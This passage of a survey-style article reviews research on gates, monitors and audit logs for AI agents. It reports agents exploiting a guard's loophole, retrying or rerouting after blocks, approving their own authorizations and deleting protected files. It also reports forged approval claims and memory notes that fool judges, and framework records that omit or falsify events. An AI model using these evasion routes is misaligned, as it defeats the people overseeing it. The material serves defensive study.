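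This works if a new violation is *exchangeable* with the examples, meaning every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. Ignoring ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The gate misses the new violation only if this score is below the fifth-lowest example's, which puts it in one of the lowest 5 places.

With 17 known violations, (*n* + 1)δ is 18 × 0.05 = 0.9, which rounds down to zero. None of them can then serve as the threshold, so the procedure blocks everything, which meets the target but makes the gate useless. A 5% target needs at least 19 known violations, and a 1% target needs at least 99.

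*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), which calibrates the separate fields of a tool call, writes the condition in a form that shows why:

(misses among the examples + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ δ.

The added 1 counts the unseen case as a miss. Even if the gate catches every example, the left side is 1/(*n* + 1), so a small sample cannot meet a strict target.

Longer tasks need more calibration data. To keep the chance of any violation in a task of *H* steps below δ, Ray's basic method allows each step a miss rate of only δ/*H*. For a 5% limit over 20 steps, that is 0.25% per step, which requires 399 known violations to calibrate. The developer can avoid dividing δ across steps by calibrating on whole tasks, but then the tasks have to be exchangeable.

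*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee holds only on average, over both the new case and the sample the developer happened to collect. One unlucky sample can produce a threshold that misses well over 5%. The guarantee also puts no limit on false blocks.

Above all, the guarantee fails if future violations differ from the examples, and an attacker will try to make them differ. Ray proves that if rewording what the judge reads can raise its miss rate by at most η per step, at any threshold, then the chance of an unsafe task is at most δ + *H*η. A developer who knew η could calibrate to a stricter target and regain the original guarantee, but how to establish that maximum remains an open problem.

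### Twenty-three judges on one test

Ray gave 23 judges the same 132 instructions from the AgentDojo benchmark, made up of 97 ordinary user requests and 35 goals that an attacker might plant. The judges had between a 66% and 86% chance of scoring a random violation above a random permitted item, a common measure on which guessing would get 50%. Larger models were not consistently better, and none was significantly better than Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model that reached 81%, but the test could easily have missed moderate differences.

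Ray then calibrated each judge on half the items and tested it on the other half. Half of 35 violations is too few for a 5% target, so all 23 gates blocked everything. With a 10% target, Gemma 2 9B missed only 1% of violations but blocked 78% of permitted requests.

These figures probably understate how well judges would perform in use, because the judges saw instructions without the surrounding conversation, and some of the attacker's goals look harmless unless one knows who asked. On a smaller set of 60 tool calls that Ray assembled, a 7-billion-parameter judge calibrated to the same 10% target missed about 6% of violations and blocked only 3% of permitted calls.

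The judges were also easy to mislead. Ray kept the threshold at 0.5 and added a short claim that an administrator had already approved the action. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges in this test. Gemma 2 9B missed 80% of violations, up from 23%. The miss rates of two Claude models fell, but the drops were small enough that they could be due to chance. A payment cap can't be misled this way, because the gate adds up amounts and ignores any claim that an exception applies.

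### Repeated attempts

A low miss rate protects poorly against an agent that can keep trying. If the gate misses each violation with probability β, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *H* attempts gets through is

1 − (1 − β)^*H*.

If the gate misses 1% of violations, the chance that at least one of 100 attempted violations gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Over 300 attempted violations, the chance rises to about 95%. If only one action in ten is a violation, the chance over 100 actions is about 10%.

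The result changes a great deal if the attempts are not independent. Suppose the agent submits the same email 100 times, and the judge always gives it the same score. Either every copy gets through or none does, so the chance that at least one gets through stays at 1%. Suppose instead that an attacker has 100 wordings of the email and knows that exactly one will fool the judge, but not which one. Each wording has a 1% chance of getting through, but an attacker who tries them all is certain to succeed. With a miss rate of 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts can therefore be anywhere from 1% to 100%.

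An agent that adapts can do better than one that guesses, because a refusal gives it a hint about what to change. The 1% figure then no longer applies to its later attempts.

A gate can reduce the chance that an agent gets through by retrying if it allows fewer attempts. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the gate misses 1% of the attempts it should block, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of three gets through is about 3%. At the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured, the chance is about 43%.

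### What agents do after a block

The formula also assumes that the agent's proposals are fixed in advance. In practice, an agent whose proposal is refused still has a task to finish, and its next proposal depends on the refusal.

An agent sometimes retries a blocked action. In tests of *LEANGUARD* (2026), a gate for tool calls, the small model Qwen3.5-2B made 271 blocked calls for 141 distinct actions, or about 1.9 tries each. When the gate gave feedback with the refusal, the average fell to 1.4. Across the five models tested, feedback also raised the share of denied actions that the agent later completed properly, for example by first getting the user's confirmation, but only from 5.5% to 9.1%.

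Ray shows why developers cannot predict such behaviour from tests without a gate. Two agents can act identically when nothing blocks them and get identical scores for their actions, but after a block, one gives up and the other may propose a new violation. The second agent needs a stricter gate, but a developer cannot identify it from any amount of ungated data, so someone has to run the agent with the gate on.

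Ray did this with Qwen2.5 7B as the agent, on AgentDojo tasks with prompt injection attacks. Each setting had 949 runs.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7B judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| 3B judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The gate with the 3B judge clearly reduced attacks, but it did so by blocking most of what the agent tried. In the 560 runs on office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the gate with the 3B judge cut the share of completed tasks from 26% to 16%. The improvement with the 7B judge was small and may have been due to chance. Since the two gates also had different thresholds, the results do not show that the smaller model is a better judge.

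Ray then reran 389 cases and compared the results case by case. With the 3B judge, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. With the 7B judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that blocking one action can steer an agent into a different attack. This is plausible, but some of the reversals may be ordinary variation between runs. Without the gate, the same 389 cases produced 45 successful attacks in the first run and 38 in the second.

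### When the gate lacks a fact

Errors also occur when the rule is exact but the gate lacks a fact needed to apply it. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, give the example of a user who asks an assistant to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files, "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay guidance that only HR and managers may see. Somebody in HR had put it there temporarily, and neither its name nor the folder listing shows that it is restricted. Any program could enforce the restriction if it had a record of who may read the file.

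Wu and Gong built 120 cases of this kind, half of them with a violation to avoid, and tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models were told to be fast and proactive, and they broke the rules in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. When the prompt included the organization's general rules, violations fell from 95% to 41%, although the models still lacked the facts about particular files and people.

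They then applied two automatic checks to the recorded runs. Of these runs, 304 contained violations and nearly 300 did not. The first check was a filter that searched the visible text for warning signs such as salary terms and sums of money. The second, called Sentinel, used a map of the organization's people, documents and permissions. Each check wrongly blocked five compliant runs, but the filter missed 182 violations and Sentinel missed only 37. Ray's theory allows this kind of improvement when a gate has more information.

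The comparison favours Sentinel because Wu and Gong designed the cases themselves and gave Sentinel a complete map. The filter was also much simpler than commercial products. In another test, Sentinel caught every violation with the complete map but only 52% on average after Wu and Gong removed half of the map's entries at random. An organization with outdated records could expect a similar drop in detection.

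A gate may also lack information about who asked for an action. Ray made 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls and text, in which the instruction came from the user in one case and from an untrusted tool result in the other. A judge that sees only the call cannot distinguish the two. When Ray included the source of the instruction, a 7B judge gave the unauthorized case a higher risk score in 116 pairs, but a 3B judge did so in only 15.

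Even a judge that tracks sources can treat influence as authority. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to pay Alice. If the agent has to look up Alice's account number, the payment depends on a tool result, but the user still chose the recipient. Some guards score a call by how strongly outside text influenced it. In all 24 of the paper's test cases, moving one such detail from the user's request to a legitimate tool result made an identical action look more like an attack. On average, this changed the score more than substituting an unauthorized action did. A threshold that raised no false alarms missed most of the unauthorized actions.

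A gate may also check the right fact but rely on a record of it that someone else can change. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) simulated an agent that handles a confidential file for one organization and may pass it to a specialist at another only with approval. A *local guard* checked the permission currently attached to the file. A *provenance guard* checked the original restriction and any approval granted since. In some cases, an ordinary step such as relabelling the file changed its current permission to "allowed". The local guard then let violations through in 22 of 96 runs, while the provenance guard let none through.

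Both guards applied their rule exactly, so the difference came from the record each one checked. The flaw in the local guard was deliberate, and the experiment measured whether models would exploit it. Nobody told the models to look for a loophole, but they knew which record the guard checked. DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of the 22 violations, and two of the four models committed none.

The weak record also affected what happened after a block. Each guard had 384 runs. The local guard blocked at least one action in 32 of its runs, and 8 of those later ended in a violation. The provenance guard blocked at least one action in 51 runs. None of those ended in a violation, and in 44 the agent then finished the task by permitted means.

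### Human approval as another judge

Many systems require a person's approval for risky actions. That person can approve a violation or refuse a harmless request, so human approval also has a miss rate and a false-block rate.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines violations that are hard to spot in a single request. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and only somebody who knows what went into the file can see the violation.

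In the study, 80 volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of which were violations. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces, so there were 120 decisions on violations and 120 on permitted requests for each interface.

| What the reviewer saw | Violations approved | Permitted requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 (55.0%) | 10 (8.3%) | 16 seconds |
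| The exact details of the action | 52 (43.3%) | 12 (10.0%) | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log | 39 (32.5%) | 15 (12.5%) | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 29 (24.2%) | 17 (14.2%) | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The last interface added no facts. Its adjusted advantage over the full log was 7.9 percentage points, but this is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Reviewers also refused slightly more permitted requests with each interface, so they may have approved fewer violations partly because they were more cautious.

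The last interface depends on a monitor that records which files each new file came from. Hossain and colleagues tested this monitor separately, without human reviewers. It flagged 107 of 120 violations, a recall of 89.2%. Of the other 13, it missed 7 and marked 6 as undecided because it lacked information. It also raised false alarms on 5 of 120 permitted actions. Without the links between files, its recall for violations spread over several steps fell from 86% to 60%.

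They then used the monitor to block both flagged and undecided actions. Each agent had 120 runs with an attack and 120 without.

| Agent | Gate | Attack runs with a forbidden effect | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Off | 52 | 104 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | On | 6 | 100 |
| Qwen3 8B | Off | 58 | 110 |
| Qwen3 8B | On | 7 | 106 |

The gate stopped most forbidden effects with little disruption, but the test conditions were favourable. The monitor had complete records, and the attacks came from 24 prepared templates. When Hossain and colleagues removed some of the records, blocking undecided actions reduced completion of harmless tasks to 77%.

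People do much worse when violations are rare. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers approved an agent's commands while working on coding tasks. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers probably did better because reviewing was their whole task and half of what they saw was a violation.

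Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them less careful. The experiment also did not compare false blocks.

It does suggest that asking a person to approve everything adds little to a good automatic judge. Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so blocking every command that either refused would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending people only the actions on which the monitor is undecided, along with a statement of what evidence is missing. Reviewers would then have fewer requests to read and more reason to read each one.

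## Where the gate sits and which routes it misses

Refusing an action protects the user only if the refusal comes before the action is carried out. Whether it does depends on where the developer puts the check. The main options are the prompt, the agent framework, the operating system of the agent's machine, and the service that receives the request, such as a bank.

| Place | Information available | What it can refuse | How an effect can go unchecked |
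|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Everything the model reads, including the user's request | Nothing; it only makes a bad request less likely | The model follows other text instead |
| Agent framework | The tool, its arguments, the conversation and earlier calls | Any call that goes through the gate | A tool skips the gate, runs in parallel with it, or starts a program that acts on its own |
| Operating system | Files opened, programs started and network connections made | Those operations, whatever program attempts them | No rule covers the file or operation, or the harm lies in content the system cannot interpret |
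| Receiving service | The final request and the service's own records | Any request to that service | The agent misuses a valid permission, or acts through a different service |

A check near the model has more information about what the user wanted. A check near the outside world has fewer routes around it.

### Rules in the prompt

A developer can quickly write a limit into the model's instructions, and most models will usually follow it. But the model reads those instructions alongside emails, web pages and stored notes, any of which may contain text presented as a change to the rules.

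Leong (2026) tested how models respond to such text in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*. In one experiment, the instructions gave the agent read-only access and the user asked for a deletion. Three models made no delete call in 150 trials. Leong then added a note to the agent's stored memory claiming that its permissions had temporarily been raised. With this note, GPT-4.1-mini attempted the deletion in 50 of 50 trials, GPT-5.1 in 3 and GPT-5.5 in none. A note of the same length that only gave a reason for the deletion had no effect.

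The newest model did best, but a larger experiment shows how hard it is to get a dependable number. Leong gave 29 models forged notes in 50 different wordings, while another note told the agent to preserve a project folder. The instructions did not forbid deletion this time. The average rate over 14,294 trials depended on what Leong counted:

- 1.21% for delete calls that named the protected folder
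- 12.9% when calls to delete a folder containing it also counted
- 20.2% for delete calls of any kind

The first version of the paper reported only the lowest figure, and Leong has since corrected it. Leong chose the rule that gives the 12.9% figure after seeing the data, which is a weakness, but it comes closest to what a user would care about, because deleting a folder normally deletes everything inside it. Under this rule, eight of the models never made a harmful call, and 13 made one in more than 5% of trials. The deletion tool was simulated, so no real files were at risk.

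Extra instructions can help a particular model. In one test, they cut GPT-4.1-mini's rate from 100% to 1%. In another, an automated attacker needed at most 50 attempts to find wording that got past the same model's strongest prompt defence every time. A similar attacker made 900 attempts against Claude Sonnet 5, and all of them failed. A developer who relies on the prompt would therefore have to test each model separately, and again after each update.

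Leong's argument for moving the check elsewhere does not depend on these rates. A model cannot tell from text alone whether the authority claimed in it is genuine, but software outside the model can check a signature.

### Stop commands in agent frameworks

Agent frameworks offer stronger controls than a prompt, including a pause for human approval, a cancel command and time limits. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six widely used open-source frameworks, counting the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph separately. The tests ran small scripted workflows without a model and recorded when each action happened. In all six frameworks, the stop commands did less than they appear to do.

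| What a user would expect | Where it failed | Where it held |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing consequential happens while the run waits for approval | Both versions of LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK | Nowhere; CrewAI asks for review only after the action |
| Resuming a run does not repeat a completed action | Both versions of LangGraph | LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK |
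| Nothing more happens after the user cancels | All six, for at least some kinds of tool | Nowhere for every kind of tool |
| A time limit prevents late effects | Both versions of LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework, CrewAI | LlamaIndex Workflows, OpenAI Agents SDK |

The approval failure is the most serious. A framework may run several steps in parallel, and when one needs approval, the framework pauses that step and lets the others finish. In one demonstration, a web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection. A faster reviewer could not have stopped it, because the request went out in the same round as the step that needed approval.

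Khan then generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph. All 577 actions that ran in the same round as the approval step went ahead during the pause, while all 363 actions that came after the approval step on its own path waited for the decision. A developer can therefore avoid this failure by making each risky action depend on its own approval. Developers are at risk if they assume that the pause stops the whole run, which is a natural reading of LangGraph's documentation because it describes pausing "graph execution". Khan calls this a mismatch between expectation and behaviour, and leaves the maintainers to decide whether it is a bug.

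How often it matters depends on how often a model requests actions together. Khan ran four models through LangGraph on three tasks that had triggered the problem before. An action escaped the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs:

- 133 of 300 with GPT-4o
- 56 of 300 with Llama 3.3 70B
- 26 of 300 with Claude Sonnet 4.6
- none of 300 with a DeepSeek model

Whenever a model requested the risky combination, the action got past the gate. The two models tested mostly made consequential calls one at a time on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, so the failure is probably rare in everyday use. These models are no longer the newest, but a better model would not fix the fault because it is in the frameworks.

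Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that every tool must ask before it acts. It goes through these checks in order:

1. If the user has cancelled the run, it refuses the action.
2. If it has already released this action, it refuses the repeat.
3. If somebody has rejected this action, it refuses again.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the action until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, it releases the action.

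With SoundGate in place, the frameworks still run steps in parallel, but a tool contacts the outside world only after SoundGate releases the action. None of the 1,200 runs let an action through during the pause. In 20 τ-bench conversations, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes and typically added about a millisecond to each. It can detect a repeated action only if the repeat carries the same identifier as the original, so the developer has to choose identifiers that survive a restart.

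SoundGate also depends on complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to it, that tool's actions go ahead without warning. A program that scans the code for unconnected tools helps, but it finds only direct calls. Khan's stronger remedy uses the operating system to block all network traffic from the tools except to SoundGate. A forgotten tool then produces an error the first time it tries to reach the network, which alerts the developer. Tools can also affect the outside through shared files or other programs on the same machine, and those routes need separate restrictions.

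### Tools that skip the check

Even careful developers can leave tools unconnected to the gate. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, built a gate for a simulated agent that arranges medical evacuations and handles casualty records. ("V&V" stands for verification and validation.) One of its rules keeps the records from unauthorized organizations. The gate tries each proposed call on a copy of the simulated world and carries it out only if the result complies with the rules.

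No attack on the finished system succeeded in 400 randomly varied scenarios, and the gate refused no legitimate sequence of actions. But when the researchers examined the gate, they found that three of the five tools that can place a record somewhere had never gone through the location check. These were the tools for creating, copying and summarizing records. The rule and the code that applied it were correct, but an agent could still bring about the forbidden result by using one of these three tools.

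An audit found one of the three gaps, an experiment with the order of steps found another, and a live agent ran into the third on its own. Kekatos and colleagues conclude that complete enforcement is "a property of the tool surface, not of the clause set", meaning that better rules cannot make up for a tool whose calls are never checked against them.

They have since added an automatic test that uses every tool able to place a record to try to put one somewhere forbidden, and passes only if each attempt is refused. This is much better than waiting for accidents, though somebody still has to notice that a new tool belongs in the test.

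The same investigation also found that the agent could approve its own requests. Some rules allow an action only after an authorization, and the agent had access to the tool that grants authorizations. The gate now records who issued each authorization and ignores any that came from the agent.

### Gates in the operating system

When an agent's tool call runs a script, a gate in the framework can check the command that starts the script, but the script may then open files, start programs and contact other computers without passing through that gate. The operating system's core, called the *kernel*, handles all these operations, so a gate there can check them regardless of what started them.

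Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, built such a gate for Linux. They first collected 1,361 rules that 64 software projects give to their coding agents. By their classification, a kernel gate could check 45% of these rules. It could check 29% of the rules from a single event, such as the deletion of a file, while another 16% require a memory of earlier events, as in "run the tests before committing". Most of the remaining rules concern the contents of files, and the rest concern matters such as how the agent explains its work.

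In ActPlane, a language model translates each rule into a small formal language, and the kernel then applies it mechanically. A rule can have one of three effects:

- *Block* refuses the operation before it happens.
- *Kill* ends the program after the operation has happened.
- *Notify* lets the operation proceed and sends the agent a message.

Only *block* meets the requirement that an action be refused before it takes effect. When the researchers had all the suitable rules translated, 66% of the resulting clauses used *notify*, 29% used *block* and 5% used *kill*. A rule that runs in the kernel can therefore still be only advisory.

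ActPlane was tested by replaying 190 sequences of agent actions, of which 114 broke a rule. It detected 77% of the violations, while three alternatives that check prompts or tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. All the systems did about equally well when the agent requested the forbidden action directly, but the alternatives missed nearly every violation that took place inside an innocent-looking program.

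ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant sequences. Most of these errors occurred because the language model had translated rules too broadly, while translating them too narrowly caused missed violations. After the model revised its rules once, detection rose to 95%. But the revision used evidence from the cases ActPlane had missed, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well it would detect violations in new cases.

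*ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) leaves less to the language model. A person lists the files and folders to protect and gives each a label. *Allow* adds no restriction, *deny* forbids access, and *no_egress* lets a program read the file but then blocks it from sending anything over the network. A model can suggest labels, but the person decides. The agent's program cannot start until the kernel has the complete list.

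The *no_egress* restriction spreads with the data. Suppose one program reads a salary file and writes a summary, and another program reads the summary. The second program also loses network access, although it never opened the salary file. The kernel doesn't examine the summary's contents, so the second program loses access even if the summary contains only today's date. Neither program can lift the restriction, which makes it hard to evade but can also block harmless work.

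ContractWarden passed all 19 of its security tests in each of 30 repetitions (570 runs). The tests covered programs that pass data to one another, network connections opened before a program reads a protected file, and failures during set-up. The designers chose the tests, so the result shows that the mechanism works as they intended. The result does not extend to files that nobody listed, some of the ways programs on one machine can exchange data, or a kernel that an attacker already controls.

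The overhead of checking in the kernel varies widely with the workload. Cui and colleagues compared the two systems on tests that do little except open and read files, while Zheng and colleagues measured ActPlane on more typical jobs.

| Work | Extra time with ContractWarden | Extra time with ActPlane |
|---|---|---|
| File tests on a virtual machine | 12–13% | 33–61% |
| File tests on a physical machine | 36–62% | 137–179% |
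| Replaying an agent's actions | Not measured | 1.9% |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | Not measured | Up to 8.4% |

The percentages are higher on the physical machine because it does the same work much faster, so the checks make up a larger share of the total time. Without any gate, one test took 0.8 seconds there and 15 seconds on the virtual machine. With 100 rules loaded, ActPlane increases the typical time to open a file from 0.58 to 13.4 microseconds. That is 23 times as long, but a language model takes several seconds for each turn, so someone using an agent would hardly notice.

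A kernel gate is less useful when a rule concerns the meaning of an action. It could restrict the email assistant to a single mail server, but it couldn't check the recipient against the approved list, because the kernel can't read an encrypted message. David and colleagues pointed out the same limit for web requests. A rule that names a particular program can also miss actions, because a different program may have the same effect.

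A restriction also has no effect if the machine's kernel does not enforce it. Khan therefore attempted a write that the rules should forbid before relying on file-access restrictions, and continued only if the kernel refused the write.

### Gates in the receiving service

A bank can refuse a transfer no matter which program, script or machine requested it. This is the strength of Schrock's Verified Execution class. If the bank enforced the assistant's daily cap of €1,000 per recipient, no mistake in the agent's software could make the bank send a recipient more than that in a day.

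But the bank has only its own records. If the assistant could also pay through a second bank, each bank could apply the cap correctly while the recipient received €2,000. The bank also can't tell whether the assistant copied an account number from a forged email.

Leong tested a small version of this arrangement with a tool that deletes files. A separate program issued a token, a digital permission that covered only certain folders, and checked every requested deletion against it. The model never had access to the token. In the 600 trials that involved a model, the models tried 83 times to delete something outside the permitted folders, and every attempt failed. In 34 of these attempts, the requested path looked permitted but led elsewhere. Comparing the text alone would have let them through, but the program blocked them because it worked out where each path led before deciding.

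The token did not protect the files it covered when hostile instructions came from a trusted sender. The agent deleted such files in 31 of 42 trials. The check worked correctly each time, but it could verify only that the permission covered the deletion, not that the user wanted it.

### Actions that widen future power

Some actions change nothing outside the system at first but increase what it can do later. *AI Space Physics* gives the example of installing a payment connector.

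Romanchuk and Bondar require a decision from the gate for these actions too, and they allow one action to have several kinds of effect. For example, an agent that signs a contract with a supplier and gains access to the supplier's ordering system in the same step both changes the outside world and widens its own power.

Whether a real gate would catch the payment connector depends on where the gate sits. A framework gate would catch it if installing a tool is a call that goes through the gate. A kernel gate can block the installation if someone has protected the agent's settings files, but otherwise the installation looks like ordinary file operations to it. The bank has nothing to check before the first payment, unless it issues the credential.

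Romanchuk and Bondar also suggest a rough measure of how much power a system has gained. It adds up everything the agent can reach within a set number of steps:

score = sum of (*w* × χ × ν).

Here *w* is a risk weight the operator assigns. The factor χ, between 0 and 1, is lower for things the agent reaches only indirectly or the operator controls only weakly. The factor ν, also between 0 and 1, reflects how long the access remains valid. Suppose email has a weight of 2 and payments have a weight of 10, with χ = 1 for both. Email access with ν = 1 gives a score of 2. Adding a payment credential with ν = 0.5 contributes 10 × 1 × 0.5 = 5, which raises the score to 7 before any money has moved.

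The result depends heavily on weights that someone has to choose. Romanchuk and Bondar offer the measure as a diagnostic aid without any guarantee, and they have not tested it.

The evacuation system contains a working check of this kind for one sort of power. It treats each place that can store records as a point on a map and each open channel as a link between points. The gate blocks any new channel that would connect a casualty record to a forbidden place, even though opening a channel moves no data. The agent can open and close channels as it works, so the gate uses the current map instead of a list of forbidden routes drawn up in advance.

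ActPlane applies a similar restriction to changes of policy. A running agent may add rules for itself and the programs it starts, but the kernel rejects any change that would weaken a rule loaded before the agent began. ActPlane gives the earlier rules higher authority because they were loaded first, whether a person or another AI system wrote them, so somebody has to check them before the agent starts.

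## Stopping or recording after the act

A gate can enforce the €1,000 payment cap exactly, because every request includes the amount. Other quantities aren't known in advance. Companies that run language models charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word, and nobody knows how many tokens a call will use until the model has finished writing.

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes an incident from late 2025 in which two agents in a research system kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The system had no budget or stop condition, and the engineers learned of the loop from a $47,000 bill. For such cases, Ye and Tan designed a monitor outside the agent that adds up the tokens after every call and halts the agent once the total reaches its budget.

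### How far a total can overshoot

Suppose the budget is 10,000 tokens, the agent has used 9,500, and no single call may use more than 4,000. The monitor allows another call because some of the budget remains. If that call uses its full allowance, the total reaches

9,500 + 4,000 = 13,500

before the monitor can halt anything. The worst case is an agent that has used 9,999 tokens and ends at 13,999. For a budget *B* and a maximum of *m* tokens per call, the final total is always less than *B* + *m*.

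This bound holds only if every call has a maximum and the agent makes one call at a time. An agent that has used 9,999 tokens and then starts five calls at once could end at 29,999. Without a maximum, a single step can exceed the limit by any amount. For example, a monitor that counted the email assistant's payments only after the bank had made them could halt the assistant after a transfer of €50,000, but could not prevent the transfer.

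Halting after the fact is therefore partial enforcement of the rule "never use more than 10,000 tokens", but under these conditions it is strong enforcement of "never use 14,000 or more". A developer who needs 10,000 as a hard limit can set the budget to 6,000, or have the software check before each call that the tokens used so far plus the call's maximum stay within 10,000. With 9,500 tokens already used, the software would then have to refuse the call or lower its maximum to 500, which might cut the model off mid-sentence.

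The number of calls is easier to limit than token use, because the monitor can count each call before it runs and, if the limit is 50, block the 51st. Time limits can be overshot, much as token budgets can. Ye and Tan's monitor checks the clock before each action, so an action that starts just before the deadline can finish well after it.

Ye and Tan tested the design on 50 research topics, each handled by a chain of three agents. In one trial, an agent used 56,000 tokens, 40% more than its budget of 40,000, before the monitor halted it. They count this as a success because the agent did stop. They also report that no trial broke their rule that the agents' budgets must add up to no more than the overall budget. An agent can overspend without breaking that rule, because it applies to the budgets assigned rather than the tokens used.

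In another experiment, agents attempted 70 coding problems with and without limits. The limits cut average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. This reduction must have come from differences such as a maximum of three rounds of revision instead of six and prompts that showed the agents their remaining token budget. It cannot have come from halting agents at the 50,000-token budget, because the published variance is too small for even one of the limited runs to have reached it. The limited agents solved 52.9% of the problems and the others 60.0%, a gap that could be due to chance.

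### What a chained log proves

With detection only, the architecture does not halt the agent, whatever total it reaches. Software records each event as an entry, signs it and links it to the previous entry. A person or another program later reviews the entries and raises an alert if something looks wrong.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires the software to sign each whole entry when writing it, so that any later change makes the signature invalid. Someone could still delete an entry along with its signature, but linking the entries makes such deletions visible.

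*aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' actions from a separate machine, uses a typical form of linking called a *hash chain*. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different one. Each row of the log holds its own number, the hash of the previous row and its own hash:

own hash = SHA-256(previous hash, row number, entry).

SHA-256 is a standard method for computing such fingerprints. Here is a small invented log, with the hashes shortened to four characters:

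| Row | Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pay landlord €400 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Pay plumber €900 | 7c1e | b23a |
| 3 | Email landlord | b23a | 51f0 |

Suppose a forger changes €900 to €90 in row 2. An auditor who recomputes that row's hash gets a different value, perhaps 09d4, instead of the recorded b23a. If the forger also writes 09d4 into row 2, row 3 still contains b23a as its previous hash, so the mismatch moves down a row. The forger has to recompute the hash of every later row to remove it.

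A forger with full control of the log can do that and produce a consistent chain. The forger can also delete the last few rows, which leaves a shorter chain with no break. An auditor can detect either change by comparing the log with a copy of the latest hash stored somewhere the forger cannot reach. In the example, that copy would be 51f0, and the rewritten log would end in a different hash.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that if an agent's operator also runs the log, outsiders still have to trust the operator. It proposes placing the hashes on a blockchain, a shared ledger that the operator cannot secretly rewrite, and mentions independent timestamping services as an alternative.

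### Acts that never reached the log

An intact chain proves that nobody has changed the entries since an outsider recorded the latest hash, but not that the software wrote true entries or recorded every act. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another chained log for agents, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no signature or chain can fill this gap. Suppose an agent sends two emails in a month, both with a person's approval. It might also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. The log would be identical in either case, with valid signatures and hashes, so an auditor who reads only the log cannot tell whether a person approved every email.

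An independent record can distinguish the two histories. In Zhao's constructed teaching example, a firm's agent keeps a signed and chained log containing three emails with attachments. The mail gateway, a server that every outgoing email must pass through, recorded four. The log passes every check even though it is missing an email. The gateway's record doesn't show who sent the fourth email, because people at the firm may have used the agent's account. Zhao therefore recommends that the gateway also record which program sent each message.

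Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, altered aider, a real framework for coding agents, so that it falsified its own record as it ran. It left out a reply from the model in 14 runs and invented one sentence in each of another 14. The framework's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Records can also lose events without any tampering. SWE-agent, a widely used framework, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model requests several at once, the framework rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In tests with GPT-5.5, this and one similar kind of rejection left gaps in 19 of 28 records. None of the 16 frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

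Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. When Dai and colleagues altered one detail in each of 115 records, one AI reviewer flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

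The researchers then kept a separate ledger outside the framework. It recorded all traffic with the model, every program the agent started and every file it changed. They compared the ledger with the framework's record to find events missing from that record and events in it that were probably false. This comparison exposed all 28 falsified records. In a later test with rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

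In the hardest test, the framework reported to the model that a failing software test had passed and wrote the same false result in its own record. The ledger's copy of the model traffic therefore contained the false result. But the ledger also held the failure code from the test program, which revealed the falsification in all 11 runs where it occurred.

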